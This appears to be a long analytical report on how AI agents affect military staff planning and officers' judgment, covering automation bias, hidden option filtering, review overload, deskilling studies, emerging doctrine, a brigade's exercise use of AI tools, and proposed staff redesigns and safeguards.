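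Before the test, the teams should work with the agent for several days on tasks it handles well. Otherwise they would be unfamiliar with it, like the participants in most of the earlier experiments, and might be more careful than a staff that has come to depend on it.

Suppose teams in the experiment catch 60 percent of the faults in a plan they believe a human wrote and 45 percent in one they believe an agent wrote. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, organisers would need about 170 faults in each group, or 17 teams with ten faults each. Some teams tend to catch more faults than others, so around 30 teams in each group would be safer. With five officers to a team, these two groups would need about 300 officers, and the group that sketches its own plan first would need another 150. A large staff college could spread the experiment over a year or two of classes.

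An officer playing the commander should hear each team's briefing and decide whether to approve the plan. The organisers could then follow each fault from the draft to the decision. A team might miss the ford, but the commander might ask about it. Or the team might find the fuel error and mention it on the last slide, and the commander might approve the plan without discussing it. If the organisers counted only the faults that the team found, they would record the second case as a success.

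## How can judgment be lost even when officers do not defer?

An officer can question every line of an agent's plan and still have little influence on it. The software may have dropped the best option before anyone saw it, or written the plan in such uniform prose that nobody noticed a missing decision. There may be more drafts than the staff can read. Officers who don't draft plans may also lose, or never learn, the skill they need to check one. The military evidence for these problems is mostly argument and planners' own observations. The measurements come mainly from hospitals, programmers and online volunteers, and those on skill loss conflict.

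### Options that never appear

In *The Triage Trap* (2026), Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, calls it a "triage trap" when ranking and filtering settle the choice before the commander weighs any alternatives. This differs from automation bias, in which the alternatives are at least visible.

Suppose an agent at the river drafts ten options, scores each from 1 to 10 on three criteria, and briefs the commander on the top three. A high score for casualties means few losses. All the scores are invented.

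| Option | Time | Simplicity | Casualties | Total, equal weights | Total, casualties tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight companies on the bank, one at the ford, one in reserve (course A) | 9 | 8 | 4 | 21 | 29 |
| Eight on the bank, two in reserve | 8 | 9 | 3 | 20 | 26 |
| Eight on the bank, two at the ford | 9 | 9 | 2 | 20 | 24 |
| Destroy the bridge and guard the ford | 7 | 6 | 6 | 19 | 31 |
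| Delay, then counterattack (course B) | 6 | 4 | 8 | 18 | 34 |
| Fall back to a ridge behind the river | 3 | 6 | 9 | 18 | 36 |
| Hold only the town | 6 | 7 | 3 | 16 | 22 |
| Hold both banks | 8 | 4 | 2 | 14 | 18 |
| Put the main force at the ford | 4 | 5 | 4 | 13 | 21 |
| Attack before the enemy arrives | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 13 |

With equal weights, the commander sees three versions of one idea. Suppose the commander then says that casualties should count three times as much as the other criteria. The staff rescores the three options in the briefing, and course A still comes first. Under the new weights, the ridge, the counterattack and destroying the bridge would all score higher than course A, but they were not in the briefing. The commander therefore ends up with the fourth-best option despite having set the priorities independently.

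Talbert's evidence is thin and mostly concerns targeting. In one training exercise, software that monitored hotel cameras gave a low rank to footage of a role-player leaving by a side exit with a lowered head and a simple disguise. When another sensor suggested the role-player had gone, an analyst rewound the video and recognised the role-player's uneven walk. The analyst could check the footage only because it was still available despite its low rank.

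Talbert proposes hiding the software's confidence score until an analyst has recorded a first judgment, and requiring a one-sentence reason for each strike. These measures would help an officer judge the options on the screen but wouldn't reveal the ones the agent left out. Talbert therefore also wants doctrine to specify when software must show competing explanations, alternative targets or its own uncertainty. This could slow a staff down, and officers under pressure may treat any such safeguard as a formality. In planning, though, a basic version would add little work. The agent could list the seven rejected options in a line each, with the reason for rejecting them, and the commander could read the list in a minute.

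The best reply to Talbert is that human staffs narrow the options too. With four hours to plan, a staff might write two courses of action and never think of the other eight. A forceful major could rule out the ridge with a remark that nobody writes down. The agent at least drafted the ridge option and can keep a record of it. A careful staff would also have rejected the three versions of course A as too alike, whoever wrote them. The agent makes the problem worse mainly when the staff can't see what it discarded, or assumes that three options chosen from ten must represent the full range.

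### Several teams, one model

Separate teams can protect a staff against narrow thinking, but less so if they all use the same model. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, call this reliance on a shared model "algorithmic monoculture". They argue that it makes people's thinking less varied, so they are less able to notice what the model misses.

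*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) summarises a 2021 study by Fügener and colleagues in which AI advice made people individually more accurate but also made their answers more alike. Groups that worked with AI were far less effective than groups that worked without it.

The two results are compatible. Suppose three planning teams work separately, and each has a 40 percent chance of thinking of the ridge. The chance that at least one team does is 78 percent. Now suppose all three start from the same draft, which includes the ridge 60 percent of the time, and no team adds it when the draft leaves it out. Each team is now more likely to consider the ridge, but the chance that anyone in the brigade does has fallen from 78 to 60 percent.

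Experienced analysts may also change how they think. In Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026), the computer scientist Morteza Dehghani warns that the step-by-step style of language models can discourage the intuitive methods that help analysts spot rare exceptions. Dehghani co-wrote an Air Force Research Laboratory paper on how these models make their users' thinking more alike.

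However, armed forces already want some uniformity, and officers attend the same colleges and learn the same doctrine so that they can understand one another's orders. A staff could also use the variation in a model's answers by asking for several drafts, but those drafts might still share an assumption, such as that tanks can't use the ford. Having one team sketch a plan before it sees any machine draft would probably protect the staff better.

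### Plans that avoid the choice

Suppose the agent's draft of course A states that the reserve company is "prepared to reinforce the bridge or the ford". If the enemy attacks both at once, the company can go to only one, and the plan doesn't specify which. The sentence seems sensible, so nobody objects. The staff briefs the plan as complete and the commander approves it, without either of them settling its most important question.

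Denzel, a Marine planner at U.S. Forces Japan, describes this danger from experience in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* (2026). Planners there used language models for real campaign planning, mostly Anthropic's Claude Sonnet through Maven on classified networks. Denzel found that the models readily produced evenly weighted objectives, long task lists and balanced lines of effort. These plans were coherent and easy to defend, but a commander still needs to decide which objectives matter more when the staff can't achieve them all. Denzel has seen staffs accept a coherent machine recommendation as a substitute for that decision.

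Faster drafting makes this more likely. When drafting was slow, planners had to spend time on the difficult parts of a plan. Now the document can be ready to brief before anyone has argued about priorities.

Denzel also gives the best reply. U.S. Forces Japan has military, diplomatic and policy responsibilities, and it answers to different authorities for them. The models wrote several neat descriptions of the command's purpose, and each failed in a different way, usually by putting one role below another. New versions were so quick to produce that the planners could compare the failures. They concluded that no single description would work and recommended that the commander accept three roles, each with its own mission. In this case, fast drafting helped the planners see where they needed a decision from the commander.

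A sceptic could object that keeping three roles is another way to avoid ranking them. Denzel answers that the commander could still set priorities within each role. That may work for a permanent headquarters with several legal duties, but it wouldn't help a brigade with one reserve company.

This first-hand account from a working headquarters is unusually valuable, but it is one planner's observation, with no comparison group that planned without AI. Denzel acknowledges that planners were tempted to write balanced plans before the software existed. A tired staff that copies last year's order can also produce a complete document that avoids the hard choice. But the old order may contain leftovers, such as the name of the wrong river, that alert a reader, and a fresh machine draft has fewer of these.

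Denzel wants staffs to present several machine-written versions with an analysis of where each one fails. At the river, the agent could write one plan that gives the bridge priority for the reserve and another that gives the ford priority. Each plan would include what the brigade expects to lose if the enemy attacks both, and the commander would then have to choose.

### More drafts than anyone can read

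Suppose five officers draft ten documents a day and each spend two hours reviewing them. That gives them 600 minutes for review, or an hour per document. If agents raise output to 100 documents and the officers still review for two hours each, every document gets six minutes. At two minutes a page, an officer could not finish reading a ten-page annex in that time, let alone compare it with the order.

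This calculation leaves out the six hours the officers no longer spend drafting. If they spend all that time on review, they have 2,400 minutes for it.

| Documents a day | Minutes each, with two hours of review per officer | Minutes each, with eight hours of review per officer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 240 |
| 40 | 15 | 60 |
| 100 | 6 | 24 |

The officers could therefore produce four times as many documents and still give each one an hour, or keep output at ten and give each one four hours. Whether agents reduce or increase the time for thought depends largely on how many documents the headquarters asks for and whether it gives the officers other work. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025), Kahn describes the hopeful case, in which software could take over technical detail and leave people more time for higher-level choices, but says this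 would happen "in a perfect world".

Hill and Gerras of the Army War College describe how people who can't keep up may hide the work they miss. Their essay, *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, takes its title from a television comedy in which two women must wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. When the women fall behind, they hide the chocolates they miss, and the supervisor, who sees none unwrapped, speeds up the belt.

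The psychological part of the argument relies on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions don't match their beliefs. An officer may believe that signing a plan means they have checked it, but have only six minutes to do so. The officer can refuse to sign, which holds up the whole headquarters, or decide that reading the summary counts as a check. The second choice is easier, and after a few weeks it may feel like normal procedure.

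Hill and Gerras expect overloaded people to improvise in three ways. They may defer too much to the software. They may bundle decisions, as when an officer approves an order and its eight annexes with one signature. Or they may change the software's settings without permission, for example by asking for shorter summaries or letting it handle more decisions automatically. An officer who bundles decisions or changes settings may never have trusted the machine's judgment.

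The essay gives no measurements, and it concerns rapid decisions about finding and striking targets. Its main testimony comes from an Israeli officer who spent about 20 seconds on each target a program proposed. Kane and Chaudhry's description of the Iran campaign's first day shows how many proposals officers can face. A planning staff usually has more control over its pace than people in a missile fight. The chief of staff can ask for two courses of action instead of ten, or tell the agents to stop sending hourly updates.

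Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that a supervisor may need to follow an agent's plans, searches and exchanges with other agents, as well as read its final document. The agent produces this material faster than a person can read it. Repeated requests for permission also lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. This too is an argument, based largely on research into office and programming tools. The closest measurement in a military-style task is CAE's experiment, in which the assistant took up its users' attention.

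Fatigue also affects human drafting. A captain writing an annex at three in the morning may leave out a unit, whereas an agent doesn't get tired. If the number of documents stays the same, a rested officer checking machine drafts may well do better than an exhausted one writing from scratch. The danger arises when headquarters use the time saved to demand more documents.

### Losing the skill, or never learning it

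The idea that AI could weaken officers' judgment has also reached a wider audience. *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* (2026), from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, announces an August *Foreign Affairs* essay by CSET's Emelia Probasco on how the Pentagon's growing use of AI could affect human judgment. Most of the evidence on skill loss comes from other occupations.

The best-known warning is a Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), which followed 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Four centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, but switched it off on some days. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in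 which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent. If the patients were comparable, the doctors were missing about one in five of the cases they would previously have caught.

However, the patients in the later period were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they had not randomly assigned doctors to use the software. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation and other changes over time as possible explanations. This was the only study in which the review found direct evidence of skill loss.

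A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after the use of similar software, and counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
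|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate before. The apparent gain among inexperienced doctors almost disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences among patients and among doctors.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Pedersen and colleagues' margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3 percent to about 23 percent. Budzyń and colleagues' margin includes a smaller loss than they reported. A drop of roughly two to five percentage points would fit both, though the studies counted slightly different things. The Norwegian result is good evidence against a large, inevitable loss of skill, but it doesn't rule out a modest one.

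A study of programmers provides better evidence about people who are still learning. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 software developers complete two tasks with a code library that was new to them. The half who could use an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on a later quiz without AI, while the others averaged 67 percent, according to Anthropic, where the research took place. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill people need to check a machine's work. The developers with the assistant were not significantly faster at the tasks.

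These developers learned less of a new skill rather than losing one they already had. How they used the assistant also seems to have mattered. Groups that asked for explanations or worked to understand the code averaged 65 to 86 percent on the quiz, while those that handed over the work averaged 24 to 39 percent. The developers chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may already have been more careful learners.

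*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among online volunteers solving fraction problems. Some worked with an AI assistant for about ten minutes and then had to do three problems alone. They solved 71 percent, compared with 77 percent for volunteers who had never had the assistant. Those who had used it mainly to get answers solved 65 percent, and those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent.

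An earlier version of the experiment produced a gap of 17 points, but its design exaggerated it. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people with AI could pass that check by copying. This removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only six of the 191 with it, so more of the weaker participants stayed in the AI group. The second experiment corrected this by testing everyone without AI at the start. Because people don't forget fractions in 15 minutes, the six-point gap probably reflects missed practice and less effort. It is weak evidence about how years of use would affect an officer.

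AI can also help people learn. In a trial of 211 people, access to an assistant raised scores on a later test taken without AI by 0.27 of a standard deviation (Contractor and Reyes, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, 2026). That would move an average student to about the 61st percentile. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, and most of it remained a week later.

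Experience may also matter. Yao describes a three-month trial with patent lawyers in which AI improved their drafting while they had it. On a later task without AI, only the senior lawyers outperformed colleagues who had never used it. The juniors did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly. A staff might see the same split if some captains question the agent's reasoning and others just forward its drafts.

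A supervisor might not be able to tell those captains apart, because both would submit good drafts. Yao studied this problem with 10,419 competitive programmers. In an open online pool, practice that looked AI-assisted was associated with slightly slower improvement, a shortfall of about 6 percent of the average gain. Among people who had reached contests that ban AI, the association was smaller and not statistically significant. Yao had to infer AI use from patterns such as solving more problems at the first attempt, so the result is only suggestive, but it supports giving officers some tests without the agent.

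The comparison with military staffs is inexact. An officer may go through the full MDMP only a few times a year, far less practice than an endoscopist gets, so planning skill could fade more quickly when an agent does the work. But planning also involves argument, rehearsal and briefing a commander, which officers would still practise. Defense One found little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring how AI affects its users, and a former senior military official told it that the pace of adoption might explain this.

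Losing some skills may be acceptable. Kahn gives the example of Navy F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer does the job more safely. An officer who can no longer work out a march table by hand has lost little, provided the software is reliable and the officer would still notice if it left out the length of the column. Finding the tasks that an order implies is different, because an officer who has always received a list of them from an agent may not know that someone should have asked about the ford.

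## How are doctrine and staff procedure changing?

Published doctrine has changed little. NATO's planning doctrine of June 2026 discusses AI only in an annex on the future, and US Army officers are still asking for a chapter on AI in their planning manual. Units have moved faster. In a training exercise, a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used AI for five planning jobs, and its officers wrote rules based on the experience. The boldest proposal would replace much of the staff with agents, and it favors the design that three chatbots rated highest.

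### What the manuals cover

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) is mainly for joint headquarters, well above brigade level, but its seven planning steps are much like those of the MDMP. Its pages on mission analysis and on developing, analysing and comparing courses of action do not mention AI. The annex on future planning tells planners to consider the use of "artificial intelligence and machine learning for data informed decision-making". For targeting, it adds "integrating digital backbone derived AI-targeting support solutions". Neither phrase specifies whether an agent may draft the mission analysis or who must check it.

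The older parts of the text still set some limits. The commander must validate the mission analysis and chooses a course of action using "personal estimate, experience and judgement" as well as the staff's recommendation. The annex on wargaming comes closest to a rule for machine output. It treats the results of mathematical models and simulations as trends that are only as good as the input figures and are only one factor to consider. An officer could reasonably apply the same rule to the losses an agent predicts.

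NATO bought its version of Maven more than a year before it published this edition, so its staffs had the software before they had doctrine on checking its output. NATO's operational command also has a more detailed planning directive, which could include rules for these checks. Britain uses the NATO text and will republish it with national additions "in due course", according to the British government's page for *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations (AJP-5)* (2019), last updated in June 2026. The page doesn't mention AI.

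In the United States, the Air Force has gone furthest. JBSA News' *Air Force releases new doctrine note on artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a note on the promise and risks of using AI across the service's core missions. The Army's planning manual, Field Manual 5-0, is further behind. Three captains from the 101st Airborne write for the Modern War Institute that it "will eventually require a chapter on AI-enabled staff processes", which implies that it had none when they wrote. The U.S. Army's *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs* announced that manual together with Field Manual 6-0, which covers how a staff is organised. A new chapter in 5-0 may not be enough, because the duty to validate an agent's work would belong at least partly in 6-0.

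In *Human-Machine Planning*, Chapa and Cantu (2025) make a similar complaint about joint planning. They write that planning teams took their present form before generative AI was in wide use, and that the technology will remain "a curiosity at the margins of doctrine" unless the teams change.

One of the largest questions is how staffs can use AI while preserving mission command, the practice of giving subordinates an intent and letting them decide how to carry it out. The Army's training command treats this question as open in Air University's *Mission Command*. In a paper listed there, Captain Stephanie Albanese warns that AI could weaken subordinates' initiative because every level of command would see the same live data. For example, a division commander who can watch a river crossing on a screen may be tempted to order a brigade's reserve to move instead of leaving that decision to the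 brigade commander.

Joint doctrine may soon change faster. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSM 5120.01D* (2025), the manual for writing joint doctrine, introduced a category for emerging practices, a 300-day revision process and a 100-day process for smaller changes. But the Pentagon wants new frontier models in use within 30 days of release, so several could be in use before even a 100-day change is finished. Rules about who checks a draft and who makes the decision would last longer than a list of particular models' faults, which would soon be out of date.

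Army doctrine writers hope AI will shorten their work, which has traditionally taken years. According to *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* (Stenson, 2026), they use it to find historical examples and start drafts. In one case, an AI tool wrote a doctrine test question from an outdated manual, and the person making the test caught the mistake only because they were an expert. A headquarters could easily have the same problem. NATO has ordered staffs to destroy the previous edition of its planning doctrine, but an agent's searches would still return a copy left in its document store.

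### A brigade at Fort Polk

The 101st Airborne's 3rd Brigade took AI tools to the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Captains Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, who served on its staff, report for the Modern War Institute that it produced three complete operation orders in about 23 hours each. They consider this much faster than most brigades there, but give no figures for the others. The brigade also followed the rule that leaves two-thirds of the available time to subordinate units, which implies that it had at least 69 hours before each operation. That pace would be far too slow at the river, where the staff has only 12 hours to plan.

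The staff used AI for five jobs:

- **Reading the division's order.** A tool pulled out stated and inferred tasks, limits, command relationships and deadlines. The brigade sent its battalions a full warning order within an hour.
- **Drafting the mission analysis.** A separate tool sorted the source documents into a structured draft for officers to correct.
- **Turning speech into an order.** Twelve hours into planning, the lead plans officer put on a headset, stood at the map and talked through a defence for 20 minutes. Intelligence and fire support officers added details. Thirty minutes later, a tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of the operation order.
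- **Keeping documents consistent.** Every change to a plan affects its timelines, task lists and synchronisation matrix. A tool drafted these so that officers could spend more time on the plan itself.
- **Asking awkward questions.** The executive officer had a tool produce questions for a staff meeting, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through 30 minutes early.

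The captains think turning speech into an order deserves the most attention from the Army. It may also be the best of the five for preserving human judgment, because the officers had to work out the defence before the tool could write anything. Its main weakness is that the officers may not discuss all of an operation order's many standard headings. If nobody mentions fuel, the tool can leave that paragraph empty or make something up. The staff did find invented control measures (the named lines and areas that keep units from colliding) that were not in the original order. A sensible instruction to the tool would be to leave such gaps blank and mark them.

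Officers developed the courses of action by hand, at the map, with the commander and the operations officer. The brigade also did not use AI for the commander's intent, the choice of decisive operation, the approval of fires, the acceptance of risk or the signing of orders. The captains call this the correct division of labour under Army doctrine. The other brigade in the division that kept models out of course-of-action development did so because the models handled terrain poorly. Better models could remove that objection, but the captains' objection would still apply because it rests on doctrine.

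Even so, the boundary is not completely firm. The tool that read the division's order could have influenced the hand-drawn courses of action without proposing any part of them, simply by missing the inferred task of guarding the ford.

The tools also gave units the wrong names, reversed phase lines (the lines on the map that mark stages of an advance) and got some travel times wrong by 30 to 60 minutes. The section chiefs caught these errors because they refused to treat the output as validated. This is good evidence that careful officers can find such mistakes, but the captains don't give a count, and their list leaves out any errors that nobody caught.

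They recommend four rules for other brigades:

1. Use AI heavily for the jobs where it helped.
2. Don't let it write the commander's intent, choose the decisive operation or produce anything that needs a commander's approval "without explicit human validation". Put these limits in the unit's standing procedures before an operation.
3. Before adopting the tools, keep one authoritative copy of each document, control its versions and name the person who validates each type of product.
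4. Assume that the network will fail, find out which tools still work without it, and rehearse planning without them.

The exception in the second rule could negate the rule. Read literally, it lets an agent write the commander's intent as long as a person validates it, but the captains say elsewhere that nobody can delegate such decisions to a machine. A brigade that adopts the rule should decide whether validation is enough.

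The fourth rule comes from a limit of the exercise. The brigade's tools were unclassified and needed a network connection, which nobody was jamming. The captains liken relying on a commercial service for writing orders to relying on water or fuel. A system that runs on one workstation, like the Brazilian Air Force's, would not need a network but would still need power and up-to-date documents.

### The Marine college exercises

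The Marine Corps Command and Staff College held five planning exercises in 2024–2025 and gave a few students a language model in four of them. Chapa and Cantu, a faculty member and a graduate of the college, drew their conclusions from student surveys and the vendor's usage data.

Students used the model most in mission analysis. Chapa and Cantu suggest this is because mission analysis calls for divergent thinking, which Marine Corps planning publications define as developing new ideas, while later steps involve sorting those ideas. The few students who kept using the model in later steps reported better answers. They may have become more skilled with practice, or students who were getting poor answers may have stopped using it.

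Students were also more eager to use the model outside their own specialty. An Army artillery officer said he turned to it much more readily when he played a supply or information planner. In the last and largest exercise, more students worked in their own fields, and those who consulted the model often got answers they already knew. Others found it easier to ask a colleague.

This pattern is reasonable but risky, because people rely on the model most where they are least able to check it. An artillery officer playing a supply planner may welcome a fuel estimate and not realize that it uses the burn rate of a lighter vehicle. At Fort Polk, the section chiefs caught the mistakes. Naming a validator for each product therefore helps only if that officer knows the subject, and a battalion with few experienced people may have difficulty finding one who does.

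Chapa and Cantu want planning teams to compare their work with the model's at set points, including mission analysis, the comparison of courses of action and risk assessment. They would also give teams ready-made prompts. This would increase use of the model, but the exercises don't show that it would improve plans, because by Chapa and Cantu's own account the college never measured success by the quality of the plans. A supply officer who found the model's answers redundant might only lose time having to read them at every step.

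### Training officers

The captains from the 101st want staff colleges to make checking and controlling AI output a core subject. The Army's Command and General Staff College already uses AI widely. In the 2024–2025 school year, language models acted as a virtual higher headquarters in its main exercise on large-scale combat, according to Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026). Major Anthony Joyce, an instructor, told the U.S. Army that the college was becoming a "no-code AI software development hub" whose graduates would bring ready-to-use tools to their new units.

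That could help units with no programmers. It could also leave a brigade with an agent that only one captain understands, and captains change jobs every few years. The unit would need a record of the agent's instructions, its test results and its known mistakes.

Stenson reports that the Army's doctrine writers have adopted a less demanding arrangement, in which everyone gets basic training and each division of the doctrine office is to have one expert, or "master gunner". The office's director compares this to teaching every soldier first aid but giving each platoon a medic. Chapa and Cantu also suggest training a small part of a team to coach the rest. Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft test gives some reason for caution about relying on the basic course alone.

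Wilcox and Metcalf want officers to make the models fail in training before using them in operations. An instructor could, for example, give students an order that an agent is known to misread and let them discover the error after they have briefed the plan, so that they see what a convincing mistake looks like. Students also need to know the subject. The doctrine writers' test question was outdated, and a course on prompts would not have helped someone who didn't know that the manual had changed.

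An essay in War on the Rocks proposes smaller, more selective military schools whose faculty combine teaching with research on war. It warns that some military AI products are "polished for show but empty in substance". Such schools could test products against the work of real staffs, which few headquarters have time to do.

### Replacing the Napoleonic staff

Most armies still organise their staffs in sections much as Napoleon's did. In Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures that haven’t changed much*, Benjamin Jensen of CSIS argues that these staffs have grown too large. Larger staffs need more coordination, and their command posts are easier for an enemy to find and hit, as Russian headquarters in Ukraine have been. Agents could take over routine work, allowing for a smaller staff that would be harder to target. The targeting argument is strong because it doesn't depend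 on agents planning better than officers. Even a worse plan may be more useful if the headquarters survives to carry it out.

*Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* (Jensen and Strohmeyer, 2025) describes three staff designs. One, the *networked staff*, keeps the existing sections but makes each smaller and gives it its own agent. At the river, the intelligence agent would pass the enemy's likely plan straight to the artillery agent, which would match targets with ammunition. Officers would review the results. The design fails if the links between the agents break, and the reviews may slow it down.

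In a *relational staff*, the sections are themselves agents. Several groups of agents each plan the whole operation within seconds, and one person, probably the commander, compares the results. One group could develop course A while another developed course B, which would give the commander real alternatives. But Jensen and Strohmeyer concede that this design depends heavily on the commander's experience, since a commander who doesn't know what to ask will get little from it.

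In an *adaptive staff*, a small team works with a planning agent on a defence of the river. Other agents then adjust the plan for supplies, unit readiness and the enemy's likely routes, and send back their changes. The team keeps revising the plan as the battle develops.

Jensen and Strohmeyer prefer the adaptive staff. They developed and tested their ideas in three workshops with experienced officers, but they base this preference on evaluations by ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They asked each model to evaluate the designs against a Chinese blockade, a missile campaign and a landing, and all three chose the adaptive one. In Defense One, Jensen writes that this design "outperformed alternatives in each case", which makes it sound as if staffs had tried it. The models evaluated only descriptions of the designs, which does not measure performance. Because the three models were trained on much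 the same writing about war, they could also all favor words such as "adaptive" and "feedback". Renaming the designs and repeating the evaluation would be an easy first check.

According to the official page for Jensen and Strohmeyer's report, the Pentagon's AI office paid for it, and Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, which sells planning agents. These ties are a reason to want independent tests. The report recommends such tests, proposing several years of wargames in which rival staff designs face the same scenarios.

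Wilcox and Metcalf object that agents "do not yet provide a sufficient foundation for significant staff reorganization". The case for reorganising assumes that language models are suitable for high-level planning, and that agents can handle the art of command as well as the science. In their tests with US Army North, models were unreliable at calculation, geography and memory, and an agent would have to rely on all three repeatedly without supervision. Newer models with proper tools have probably fixed some of these problems. Wilcox and Metcalf expect the technology to improve, but argue that this wouldn't solve the deeper problem of commanders losing control of a process they couldn't follow.

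A more practical objection comes from Fort Polk, where section chiefs caught the wrong unit names and travel times. The relational staff would have no section chiefs, so one commander would have to notice a bad burn rate, a missing ford and an impossible timeline in several plans at once. A networked staff would keep more of the chiefs' expertise. Any trial of a smaller staff should therefore measure how many errors the staff misses as well as how fast it works.

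Wilcox and Pfaff make a reasonable argument for changing the staff. They write that armies will underuse generative AI if they only use it to speed up existing processes, and that units should experiment to find new uses. One example is the brigade's method of talking through a plan and having software write the order, which changed how the staff worked without removing anyone from it.

### Commanding agents, automating officers

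Some proposals focus on how officers should manage agents rather than on how staffs are organised. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026) wants the Pentagon to treat agents as subordinates. Units would place agents under commanders, qualify them on real tasks and run them on models the units control, while people would remain responsible for the risk. The evidence comes from Nichols's home computer lab, where agents look for underpriced graphics cards. This is a poor guide to planning the defence of a river, because officers cannot find out whether an agent was right as quickly as someone buying a graphics card can.

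The idea of qualifying agents task by task is more useful. Nichols cites test records in which Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task on all six attempts but failed twice on a ten-second task that a much older model had solved. A staff therefore can't assume that an agent that writes a good operation order will also read a table correctly. The comparison with soldiers fails when the headquarters changes models, because the new model would have to qualify again for every task.

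Canter (2026), in *Automating the Action Officer*, describes the work of Pentagon staff officers in five stages: receiving a request, assigning it, analysing it, producing a paper or briefing, and following up. Canter thinks agencies can automate much of this work but should choose carefully where. Too much automation could weaken officers' thinking and make it less clear who is accountable, while too little would leave slow procedures in place. Uneven automation could leave teams poorly coordinated.

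A brigade's staff work could easily be automated unevenly. Suppose the intelligence, operations and logistics sections work at the same time, and each needs four hours to prepare its part of a briefing. If agents cut the intelligence and operations work to one hour each, the briefing still takes four hours to prepare because everyone must wait for logistics. The staff might use the spare three hours to think, or it might brief the plan without a proper supply estimate.

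Guidance for larger headquarters is also appearing. *Outpacing the Pacing Threat* (Pharathikoune, 2026), an Army paper, sets out six steps for bringing AI into corps and divisions. Among NATO members, a handbook from the JAPCC, a centre for air power, describes AI as supporting decisions, not replacing human judgment. Neither document has the authority of a planning manual.

### Safeguards and their costs

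Five safeguards come up repeatedly in these accounts. Each takes some of the time that agents save.

| Safeguard | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Human estimate first:** officers sketch the problem before they see a machine draft | Perhaps half an hour at the start | Wilcox and Metcalf recommend it. Cadets who answered before getting advice seldom gave up a right answer, but nobody tested the reverse order. |
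| **Compulsory comparison:** officers compare their work with an agent's at set points | Reading time, often for things that experts already know | Chapa and Cantu propose it but don't measure its effect on plans. |
| **Red-team agent:** an agent looks for weaknesses and asks questions | Minutes to produce the questions, longer to answer them | The brigade at Fort Polk found it useful but gives no count of faults found. |
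| **Validation:** a named officer checks each type of product | The most officer time, and more with every extra document | Section chiefs at Fort Polk caught real errors. Nobody knows how many they missed. |
| **Rehearsal without tools:** the staff plans an operation unaided | An exercise of perhaps a day | The captains recommend it. Studies of skill loss in other jobs conflict. |

The order of the first two matters because officers who write their own estimate before reading the agent's have two views of the problem to compare. If they read the agent's version first, the comparison may only anchor them to it. The War College's July wargame showed that delaying the use of AI is no guarantee against this. A written sketch should work better than a delay alone because it gives officers something definite to compare with the draft. Fort Polk's talk at the map served much the same purpose with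 little extra work, since the staff had to explain the plan anyway.

A red-team agent helps most when it finds faults that people miss. Suppose a human validator catches 60 of every 100 errors and the agent catches 40. If the errors each one catches are unrelated, together they will find 76 on average. If the agent finds only errors that the validator would have caught anyway, the total stays at 60. A red-team agent that uses the same model as the agent that drafted the plan may well overlook the same problems.

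Rehearsing without tools prepares staff for a network failure and helps keep their skills from fading. Wilcox and Metcalf suggest a smaller version for everyday work, in which officers stop using AI as soon as they feel they no longer understand the plan. But an officer reading a fluent draft may not notice that they have stopped understanding the plan. Asking the officer to explain it at the map, without the slides, would be a better test and take about ten minutes.

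At the river, a sketch, a comparison and a red-team session might take half an hour each, and validation two hours. The agents would have to save the staff more than three and a half of its 12 hours to produce a net gain, although a good staff would also do some of this checking on a human plan. If time runs short, officers can limit validation to the facts the plan depends on, such as the bridge's load limit and the reserve's fuel. They still have to make the sketch before reading the agent's plan, because afterwards they can't form a view independent of it.

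## Who answers for a plan that a machine drafted?

The commander answers for an order, whoever or whatever drafted it. US Navy regulations, for instance, let a commanding officer delegate details to subordinates, but the commanding officer remains responsible for the whole command. This rule doesn't settle what responsibility should fall on the officers who approved a faulty draft, the office that bought the software, or the company that built it. Laws and policies on military AI don't help much yet, because most concern weapons.

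### What a commander should have known

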